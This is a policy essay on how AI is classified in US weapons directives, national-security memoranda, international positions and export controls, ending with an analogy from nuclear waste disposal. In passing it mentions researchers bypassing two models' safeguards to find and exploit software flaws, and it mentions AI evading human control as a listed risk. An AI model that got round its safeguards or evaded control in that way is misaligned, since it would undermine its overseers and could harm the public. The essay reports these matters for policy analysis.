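The directive requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to complete its attacks "within a timeframe and geographic area" that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The directive sets no specific times or distances. An operator might, for example, limit a munition to 40 minutes and a square five kilometres on each side. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, an approved autonomous weapon may continue within those limits but must stop when it reaches them.

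This rule limits how long an attack may last. If a munition is stored for ten years and then flies for 40 minutes, the limit applies only to the flight.

The rules on retesting cover more of the weapon's life. After its first operational tests, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E". Verification and validation (V&V) check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, and T&E is test and evaluation. The aim is to ensure that a change has not weakened critical safety features. Retraining the munition's model on new photographs would count as a change.

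New senior approval is also required when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much from the approved ones that they fall outside what officials agreed to. The comparison is with the approved weapon, not the latest update, which is the better baseline because small changes can add up. Suppose each of ten updates changes how the munition classifies 2% of test images, and never the same images twice. No single update looks important, but after the tenth the munition classifies 20% of the images differently from the approved weapon. As with marginal risk, comparing each version only with the one before would miss this. The directive doesn't specify how large a difference is substantial.

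The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. This helps fill a gap in MIL-STD-882E, which the directive also applies to these weapons but which prescribes no test for drift. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

It is less clear how often this monitoring happens. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. The survey does not measure compliance with the directive, because it asked about a separate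 Pentagon memo on responsible AI and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the Pentagon division that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### Sorting by consequence

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) sorted national security uses of AI, other than weapons, by the harm they could do. It prohibited some uses and required extra safeguards for others, which it called "high-impact".

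The framework prohibited nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove a human from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons. Some prohibitions were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, but only if it tested the system rigorously throughout the system's life and if trained staff oversaw the estimates.

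A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to safety, rights or national security. Examples included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action. Another was malicious software that let AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risked the software spreading by itself. This example is the closest to a long-lived hazard, because the agency that released the software might be unable to retrieve it.

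Before a high-impact use, the agency had to compare the benefits with the risks and test the system in a realistic setting. It could not go ahead unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Afterwards it had to monitor the system regularly and have people review it "at appropriate intervals".

The same language model could count as low-impact when it summarised foreign newspapers and high-impact when its summaries helped decide who went on a watch list. This is sensible because the two uses can do very different amounts of harm. But the model may remain on the agency's computers and in its backups after the agency stops using it.

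The framework would not have classified the loitering munition at all, because it left AI in weapons to Directive 3000.09.

### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It rescinded the memorandum behind the 2024 framework, along with "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out the earlier memorandum, so it almost certainly lapsed too. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems.

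NSPM-11 contains no list of high-impact uses. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment, while ensuring that systems are reliable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it when needed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy organisation EPIC describes the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights as lip service.

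One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier cutting them off during a war, but it could also make a faulty model harder to withdraw. OpenAI withdrew the update to GPT-4o from every user on its own authority. To do the same, a supplier covered by this provision would first have to convince the government that the fault was serious.

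The White House also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a yearly review after that. The review covers the policy, not each weapon in service.

As of early December 2026, the 2023 edition of the directive was the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the changes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, described plans for a new headquarters to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes, but did not mention an update to the directive. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

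Critics disagree about how much needs to change. A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would reduce the risk if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026) thinks the existing definitions need tightening but not replacement, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

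Congress could also make parts of the directive harder to remove. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it leaves that phrase as vague as the directive does. The full Senate had not yet taken up the bill when NOTUS reported on it.

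### AI that initiates the action

The Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

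These passages are in a chapter about the future and do not authorise a particular weapon. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone, and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That statement is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing the present.

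Moving to human monitoring could change the quality of oversight even if the number of people stayed the same. Suppose one officer reviews proposed targets for eight hours a day. The officer would have 16 minutes for each of 30 proposals, but only one minute for each of 480. Classifying systems by the human's role would give both arrangements the same label.

The doctrine also concerns planning software, which may not count as a weapon system under Directive 3000.09. If it does not, a program that proposes targets to a staff officer could influence hundreds of strikes without the senior review required for a single model of autonomous munition.

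### The case against one category

*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper that uses the armed forces as its main example, argues that "military AI" covers too many different systems to be a useful category. The paper sorts these systems by type and function and discusses each one's problems separately. An objection to one type may not apply to another, so critics and policy makers should say which systems they mean.

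Some projects in the auditors' survey identify targets on the battlefield, others process surveillance data, and others help commanders make tactical decisions. These systems can fail in different ways. A target recogniser may mistake a bus for a tank, while a planning tool may recommend a poor plan that tired officers accept without checking. Better training images could help with the first problem but not the second.

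Autonomy and AI can also occur separately. Some naval guns have been able to detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves since the 1980s, without any learned model. A program that translates intercepted radio messages may use a very capable model but have no control over any weapon.

How long the harm from a military AI system lasts depends on the system's function. If a munition hits the wrong vehicle, the deaths are immediate and irreversible. If surveillance software wrongly labels someone as a threat, the label may stay in databases for years and spread to allied agencies. A planning tool could cause harm more slowly still, if officers who rely on it lose the ability to plan without it.

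Classifying AI by function works less well when one general-purpose model performs several functions. The same language model might translate messages, summarise intelligence and draft plans, so a hidden defect could affect all three. Reviewers who assess each function separately might not notice that they share a model. An armed force would need to record which model each system uses as well as what the system does.

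### Britain, NATO and China

Britain puts less weight on classes of weapon. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could supervise the weapon in real time or set its limits beforehand. The munition could therefore search for tanks inside a set area if commanders judged that those limits gave them enough control.

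British and American officials can also mean different things by "autonomous". A 2017 British doctrine publication reserved the word for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". A munition that searches an area for tanks cannot understand intent, so it would be automated under that definition, although it is autonomous under the American one. A British promise not to build fully autonomous weapons would therefore rule out less than an American reader might expect.

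NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out principles but does not classify weapons. Members agree that their AI should be lawful, that people should remain responsible for it, and that its makers should be able to explain how it works and reduce bias. Two principles concern systems in service. Reliability calls for testing across the entire life cycle, and governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's ethical principles contain very similar language. Each member decides how to apply NATO's principles to its own forces.

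China's position papers for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, from 2018 and 2022, give a much narrower definition. The weapons that China calls unacceptable have five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control for the whole of a task, they cannot be stopped once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve, meaning that they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

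This is the only one of these definitions that treats change over time, which it calls evolution, as a defining feature. But China lists the features together, so an evolving weapon with an off switch would seem to fall outside the definition. The munition would too, because its operator can abort the attack and its model does not learn in flight. A definition this narrow lets a government support a ban while developing most of the weapons that other states want to restrict. The papers are diplomatic statements and do not show what rules the Chinese armed forces follow.

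### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. At their review conference in November 2026, they set a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on these weapons. They did not decide whether it would be a binding protocol, like the treaty's protocol on mines, or a political declaration, which governments could ignore without breaking the law.

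Supporters of a treaty, among them Austria, Brazil and Pakistan, have argued that a machine should not decide to kill a person. They also worry that nobody would be clearly responsible for an unlawful attack, and that cheap autonomous weapons would spread to armed groups. Voluntary national rules, such as the 2024 US framework, which lasted less than two years, offer little protection against these dangers because a government can change them whenever it likes.

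Russia, India and the United States have resisted binding rules. They argue that the law of war already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. India has called a treaty premature while the technology is still changing. The United States has also argued that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians, and a paper it submitted in 2018 gave the example of munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves. Such munitions leave less danger behind after a failed attack, which is a good argument against banning autonomy altogether but a weaker one against a treaty, since a treaty could require these mechanisms, as Amended Protocol II does for some mines.

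The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a middle course: banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the duration, area and scale of use for the rest. As in the US directive, duration means how long an attack lasts.

Binding rules would last longer than a declaration, but the need for consensus could weaken them. Supporters could instead write a separate treaty, as many states did with the Ottawa Convention on mines, though the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons might not join.

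### One munition under each scheme

The loitering munition has no single class. The table is based on a munition that attacks only vehicles, has an operator who can abort an attack while the link works, and uses a model that does not learn during flight.

| Scheme | What the class depends on | Result for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Who selects the target | Semi-autonomous if the operator picks the tank; operator-supervised autonomous if it hunts by itself and the operator can intervene; autonomous if its design lets it hunt without that supervision |
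| 2024 US framework | Consequences of the use | None, because weapons fall under the directive |
| Functional taxonomy | Task of the software | Target recognition, with target selection added in hunting mode |
| British policy | Whether human involvement suits the context | No fixed class; acceptable if supervision or preset limits give enough control |
| NATO principles | Conduct expected of members | No class; the principles apply in every mode |
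| China's position | Five features, including evolution | Outside the unacceptable class |

Switching a system to a different mode changes its American classification within seconds. After ten years in storage, its classification is still the same under all the frameworks, even if tanks look quite different by then.

### What the schemes leave unrecorded

None of these schemes classifies a model by how long it stays in service, so a weapon with a month-old model and one with a ten-year-old model can fall into the same class. Directive 3000.09 and NATO's principles require attention throughout a system's life, and the 2024 framework required periodic reviews, but neither the directive nor the principles set a date on which approval expires. If nobody modifies a munition and the people monitoring it fail to notice that its surroundings have changed, a review might never become due.

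Of these schemes, Directive 3000.09 has the strongest rules on changes to a system. It requires new tests after a modification and new approval after a substantial one. The Pentagon could also adapt a record-keeping rule that it introduced for AI-assisted programming in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A similar record for the model inside a munition would show how much it had changed since officials approved it.

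The schemes say least about copies. The directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it harder for an enemy to open a captured weapon and read what is inside. These help, but they have to work many times. Suppose that an army fires 3,000 munitions and 2% land intact in enemy territory, which puts 60 copies of the model within the enemy's reach. If each mechanism has a 95% chance of protecting its copy and they fail independently, the chance that all 60 hold is:

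0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

With these illustrative figures, the enemy would have about a 95% chance of extracting at least one copy of the model. It would need only one to look for ways to fool the munition or to use the model in its own weapons. The army could retrain the munitions still in its depots. The weapon's class would stay the same throughout, and the directive doesn't specifically require the army to keep count of the munitions that landed intact.

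## How dual-use controls classify AI

The chip and the AI model inside a munition may both have started as civilian products. Most weapons rules apply only once an army uses them. Before that, governments rely on dual-use controls, which determine who may receive an item and sometimes who may see it first. In 2026 the United States applied these controls to AI models as well as to the chips that run them.

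### Two meanings of dual-use

*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reports that a US government office coined the term "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that had peaceful purposes but could also lead to weapons of mass destruction. Export officials now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. In debates about science and society, it refers more broadly to technologies with a good intended use and a harmful unintended one.

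The broad meaning of "dual use" can cover almost anything, even a kitchen knife, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They suggest limiting the term to technologies that could cause large-scale harm.

A model can be dual-use in one sense and not in the other. Software that predicts when a lorry's engine will fail has both civilian and military uses, but it is hard to see how anyone could do large-scale harm with it. A voice-cloning model for people who have lost their speech may have no military customers, but fraudsters could use it against thousands of victims. Large language models are usually dual-use in both senses.

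The two meanings of "dual use" lead to different controls. Governments license exports to control military use, and they review research before it is done or published to prevent harm of any kind. US biosecurity advisers listed seven kinds of experiment that need such a review, including any that make a germ or toxin more stable, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapt the list to language models and want research on powerful generative AI to face similar scrutiny. The biosecurity list comes closer to addressing persistence than export controls do, because a more stable germ or toxin stays dangerous for longer.

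Research reviews can be short-lived. In the early 2010s, scientists altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Restrictions on publishing the work lasted only a few months and ended once the researchers revised their article.

### Lists and purposes

Most export controls are based on lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, agrees on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member applies through its own laws. The European Union has a similar list in an annex to its 2021 dual-use regulation, and the United States has the Commerce Control List. An entry describes an item by properties that an exporter can measure, such as the speed of a chip or the purity of a metal.

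The Chemical Weapons Convention instead defines a weapon by its purpose. Under its general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Water companies keep tonnes of chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's lists, but an army that fills shells with it breaks the treaty. The lists mainly determine what inspectors check. Using a Novichok nerve agent as a weapon was already illegal when attackers did so in Salisbury, England, in 2018, even though that family of chemicals was not yet listed.

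In both the EU and the United States, exporters can need a licence even for an item that is not on a control list if they know, or the government has told them, that the buyer wants it for weapons of mass destruction.

A purpose rule would be harder to enforce for AI models than for chemicals. Inspectors can question a factory that holds 200 tonnes of a chemical but needs only two. One copy of a model, however, is enough for any purpose, so an inspector would learn nothing from the number of copies. The seller's intentions are also a poor guide to how a product will be used. Boulanin and colleagues note that the drone maker DJI publicly opposes the use of its products in combat, and that armies have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

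### One chip, step by step

Suppose a supplier wants to send 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are commonly used to train AI, to a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia. The supplier first has to establish whether US export rules apply. They do, even though a factory in Taiwan makes the chips, because the rules cover some foreign products that depend on US technology. The supplier also checks that the chip isn't on the State Department's separate list of military equipment.

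Next it looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List. The likely one is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the limits on advanced chips that the bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had introduced a year earlier. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

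2,000 × 8 = 16,000

The main part of the entry starts at 4,800, so the H100 is well above the limit.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on where it is going. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that until November 2026 suppliers needed one to ship to about 40 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on. US-based buyers in these countries are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. The supplier in the example now needs a licence. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips for the United Arab Emirates also need one unless only preapproved companies are involved.

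The supplier must also find out who will use the chips. Under a new test described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company that rented all 1,000 chips would have 16 million TPP, which is over the limit. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked data centres. The test exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

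In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips going to China and Macau. One condition caps shipments of a product to those two destinations at 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

The chips can need a new authorisation years after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre must get the bureau's permission before it starts using its existing chips to provide restricted access. Operators that were already providing such access when the rule was published have 90 days to obtain a licence. This control follows a hazard further through its life than any other in this section, which is possible because the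 chips have owners and sit in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

The bureau may have gone beyond its legal powers. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

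### One set of weights, step by step

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau issued a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added new chip controls and created entry 4E091, which covers the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). At 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 H100 chips running nonstop would take nearly four months to reach that number.

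If a US developer had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wanted to keep a copy on servers in India, the 2025 export rule would have covered the model because its weights were not public and its training total was twice the limit. The rule required a licence for every foreign destination, with exceptions for companies based in certain allied countries. India was not one of those countries, so the developer would have needed a licence.

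If the developer had published the weights, it would have needed no licence to share them with anyone. US export rules generally exclude published information, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, section 734.7 of the regulations applies this exception to widely disseminated software. The EU and Wassenaar lists also exempt technology in the public domain. The 2025 rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. Exempting published models is logical, since a licence system serves no purpose when anyone can download them. But this means that export control ends at publication, when the weights also become impossible to recall. Under the 2025 rule, one company's open release could also have lifted the control on other companies' less powerful closed models.

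Entry 4E091 never had any practical effect. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gave 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 chip rule formally removed the entry, which had been on the list for 22 months.

The developer's weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, so the developer would have to check whether they count as technology for making or using another listed item. If they don't, they fall into a residual class called EAR99, whose export needs a licence mainly for embargoed countries, banned recipients and prohibited uses.

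| Weights | January 2025 rule, if enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Licence for most foreign recipients | Usually no licence |
| Closed, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Published, any size | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private letter. Just Security reports that the department has done so fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. On 12 June 2026, it sent such a letter to Anthropic about two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use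 the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

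Mayer Brown describes the letter as new because it appeared to control a model itself, not just its weights or source code, and because it treated remote access through an online service as an export. The department relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the requirement to foreigners from all countries. An Anthropic customer sued. The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) shows that Congress also had questions about this use of export powers.

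The letter took effect quickly because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It would have had no such effect on published weights.

### Models that governments want to see first

A government can also classify models to learn about them. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model with safeguards still met the definition, which is sensible because users can remove them.

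Despite the name, the definition did not require a military use, so it was closer to the broad meaning of dual-use. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the bureau later used for 4E091. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. The order also commissioned a study of models with widely available weights, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring but not restricting them for the time being. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) recounts.

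The current executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a class of "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models.

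Testing what a model can do is a more direct way to classify it than counting training operations. But the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus if it were poor at hacking, and outsiders cannot check the threshold because it is secret. The order also does not provide for testing a model again after its release, when new tools may have made it more capable.

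The 30 days could still reduce long-lived risk. The order sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry find software flaws and distribute repairs. An installed repair protects users against that flaw for as long as they keep the software, no matter who has a copy of the model by then. With an open-weight model, the 30 days may be the last chance to repair such flaws before attackers have the model too.

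### Telling civilian and military uses apart

Export controls assume that officials can find out what a buyer will do with an item. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two variables that affect how hard this is. Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely and deeply both the armed forces and the civilian economy have adopted the technology.

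Vaynman and Volpe conclude that a technology with low distinguishability and high integration is the hardest to monitor. Low distinguishability means an inspector needs more information to be sure of the technology's purpose. High integration makes an inspection more likely to expose military secrets, so a government has more reason to refuse it.

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies these variables to large general-purpose models. Hickey works for OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments treat such models. He rates their distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power and high for military hardware. Data and chips have too many ordinary uses to reveal much by themselves, whereas a missile launcher leaves little doubt about its purpose. Military hardware can also reveal a system's limits, which a general-purpose model does not. In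 2009, for example, Russia could accept US Aegis missile defences in the Black Sea because they would not have worked well against Russian missiles.

Integration is also high and increasing. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks. If one of these companies ran models for hospitals and for the armed forces in the same data centre, an inspector trying to confirm that a particular model was civilian might have to look at computers that also held military plans.

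A model's classification as civilian or military could also change soon after an inspection. An owner can turn a civilian model into a military one by fine-tuning it, which costs far less than the original training. Hickey suggests that inspectors would learn more about an owner's intentions from the fine-tuning data than from the much larger and more general pre-training data. They would have to return after every new round of training. A uranium enrichment plant also needs repeated inspections, but converting it to make weapons material takes time and leaves physical traces.

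Hickey thinks chips are the most promising thing to track, since training a leading model takes huge numbers of them. But he calls chip controls a coarse tool, because they restrict civilian and military work alike. He also expects most weapons to use older chips, so the controls would have less effect on the weapons themselves.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take this many after t years:

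10^26 / r^t

If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that first took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. A developer could then train a model with the same capability using about a ninth of the 10^26 limit.

The rate is uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that it falls by a factor of about four a year. The table shows how much the range matters.

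| Yearly fall | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would have to test models directly to know how far to lower it, because the slowest and fastest estimates differ by a factor of about 220 after five years.

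Over time, a fixed limit also covers models that nobody is worried about. Hickey cites a trend from 2015 to 2022 in which the computing power used to train the most advanced models doubled about every ten months. At that pace, the largest training runs grow from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in under three years. Once many companies train at that scale, the limit covers ordinary products and misses smaller models with the capabilities that originally worried officials.

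Chip limits become outdated in a similar way. If, each year, better methods triple the work a given chip can do, a data centre just under the 12 million TPP limit could, two years from now, do work that would take 6,750 H100 chips today. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have stayed below the 4E091 limit for as long as it existed, even if later tools had made it as capable as models above the limit.

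### SIPRI's four dimensions

Many harms from civilian AI involve no export that a government could license. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, when the law restricted campaigning, a fake recording appeared online in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, but researchers disagree about whether the recording was the reason. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) with the UN's disarmament office, sort risks along four dimensions to cover such cases as well as weapons.

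| Dimension | Main distinctions |
|---|---|
| Causal pathway | Misuse, accident, or structural change in society |
| Characteristics of the AI | General-purpose or specialised |
| Domain of impact | Political, cyber or physical |
| State of knowledge | Known or speculative |

The fake recording was a misuse in the political domain, and a known risk. The structural pathway includes slow harms like those Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. It also includes the effects of the controls themselves. Boulanin et al. argue that open release could help armies and criminals, but restricting access could push countries without advanced AI towards other threats.

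A small group of experts also rated their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. For political misuse, 14 of 15 gave the highest rating, compared with 9 of 15 for cyberattacks and 1 of 14 for physical attacks. The experts disagreed much more about accidents and structural change, because these scenarios depend on how AI develops. Specialists also tended to judge risks from the viewpoint of their own field. AI researchers worried that models would make biological weapons easier to design, while biosecurity experts pointed out that an attacker also needs money, skill and intent.

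The four dimensions do not include duration. A voice-cloning service that its owner can close tomorrow and a downloadable model that does the same thing could both be described as misuse, specialised, political and known. An assessor could add a fifth dimension for how long the source of the risk will last and whether anyone can withdraw it.

### What lists do well and what they miss

Exporters like lists because they are clear. An H100 supplier can compare the chip's performance score of 16,000 with the threshold of 4,800 and know that the chip is controlled without asking anyone, and a prosecutor can prove the same fact in court. The June 2026 letter was not clear in this way. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Other developers could not tell whether their own models might be next.

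Rules based on purpose adapt better to new technology, but they depend on knowing what people intend. A government can enforce a limit on chips by checking shipping records, but it would have to know what thousands of users were asking a model to do to enforce a ban on harmful uses.

Control lists are clear partly because they leave out anything an exporter cannot measure on the day of shipment, including how long the item will remain dangerous. A US export licence usually expires after four years, but the expiry only stops further shipments, and the buyer keeps what it has already received. This matters less for chips, because they wear out or become obsolete, and the November 2026 rule covers later changes in their use. Model weights do not wear out and currently have no entry on the list, and even 4E091 would have stopped applying to a model as soon as its developer published it.

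Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could list dangerous models in 0Y521, a holding category for new technologies, once it has worked out which technical properties matter. Entries in this category expire after one year unless the bureau extends them or moves the item to a permanent entry. Officials would therefore have to reconsider at least once a year whether a threshold was out of date, but they could do nothing about copies that had left the country while it was too high.

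## Methods from nuclear waste disposal, tried on AI

Export officials assess an item when it ships, whereas engineers who bury nuclear waste have to assess its safety over 10,000 years. Because they can't test a repository for that long or count on anyone to look after it, they estimate how much radioactive material could escape, how likely that is, and how much those estimates depend on people guarding the site. An assessor can ask the same questions about an open-weight model, although several parts of the method rely on physics that has no equivalent in software.

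### A repository in salt

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a mine about 650 metres down in a salt formation near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The US Department of Energy (DOE) buries waste from its nuclear weapons programme there, such as gloves, tools and lab coats contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. Salt under pressure flows very slowly, so the walls should eventually close around the waste.

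DOE runs the site, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether it meets the long-term safety standard. According to EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*, the agency first certified the site in 1998 and last recertified it in May 2022. EPA expected DOE's next application by 26 November 2026. Nuclear News' *DOE plans to expand WIPP’s capacity and operational life* (2026) reports that in August 2026 DOE extended the site's planned operation by 50 years, to about 2083. The 10,000-year period starts only when workers have filled and sealed the shafts, so if they did so in 2083, it would run until 12083.

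The standard is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiation Protection Programs* (2015). DOE must show a "reasonable expectation" that over 10,000 years the site will meet two limits on everything that escapes:

- less than a 1 in 10 chance that the total exceeds a set quantity
- less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that it exceeds ten times that quantity

The set quantity depends on the isotope and on how much waste the site holds. For plutonium it is 100 curies (a unit of radioactivity) per million curies of the long-lived waste that WIPP takes, so a repository with three million curies has a plutonium limit of 300 curies. If several isotopes escape, assessors divide each release by its limit and add the fractions. The limit for americium-241 at the same repository would also be 300 curies, so a release of 150 curies of plutonium and 90 of americium would count as 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8 of the set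 quantity.

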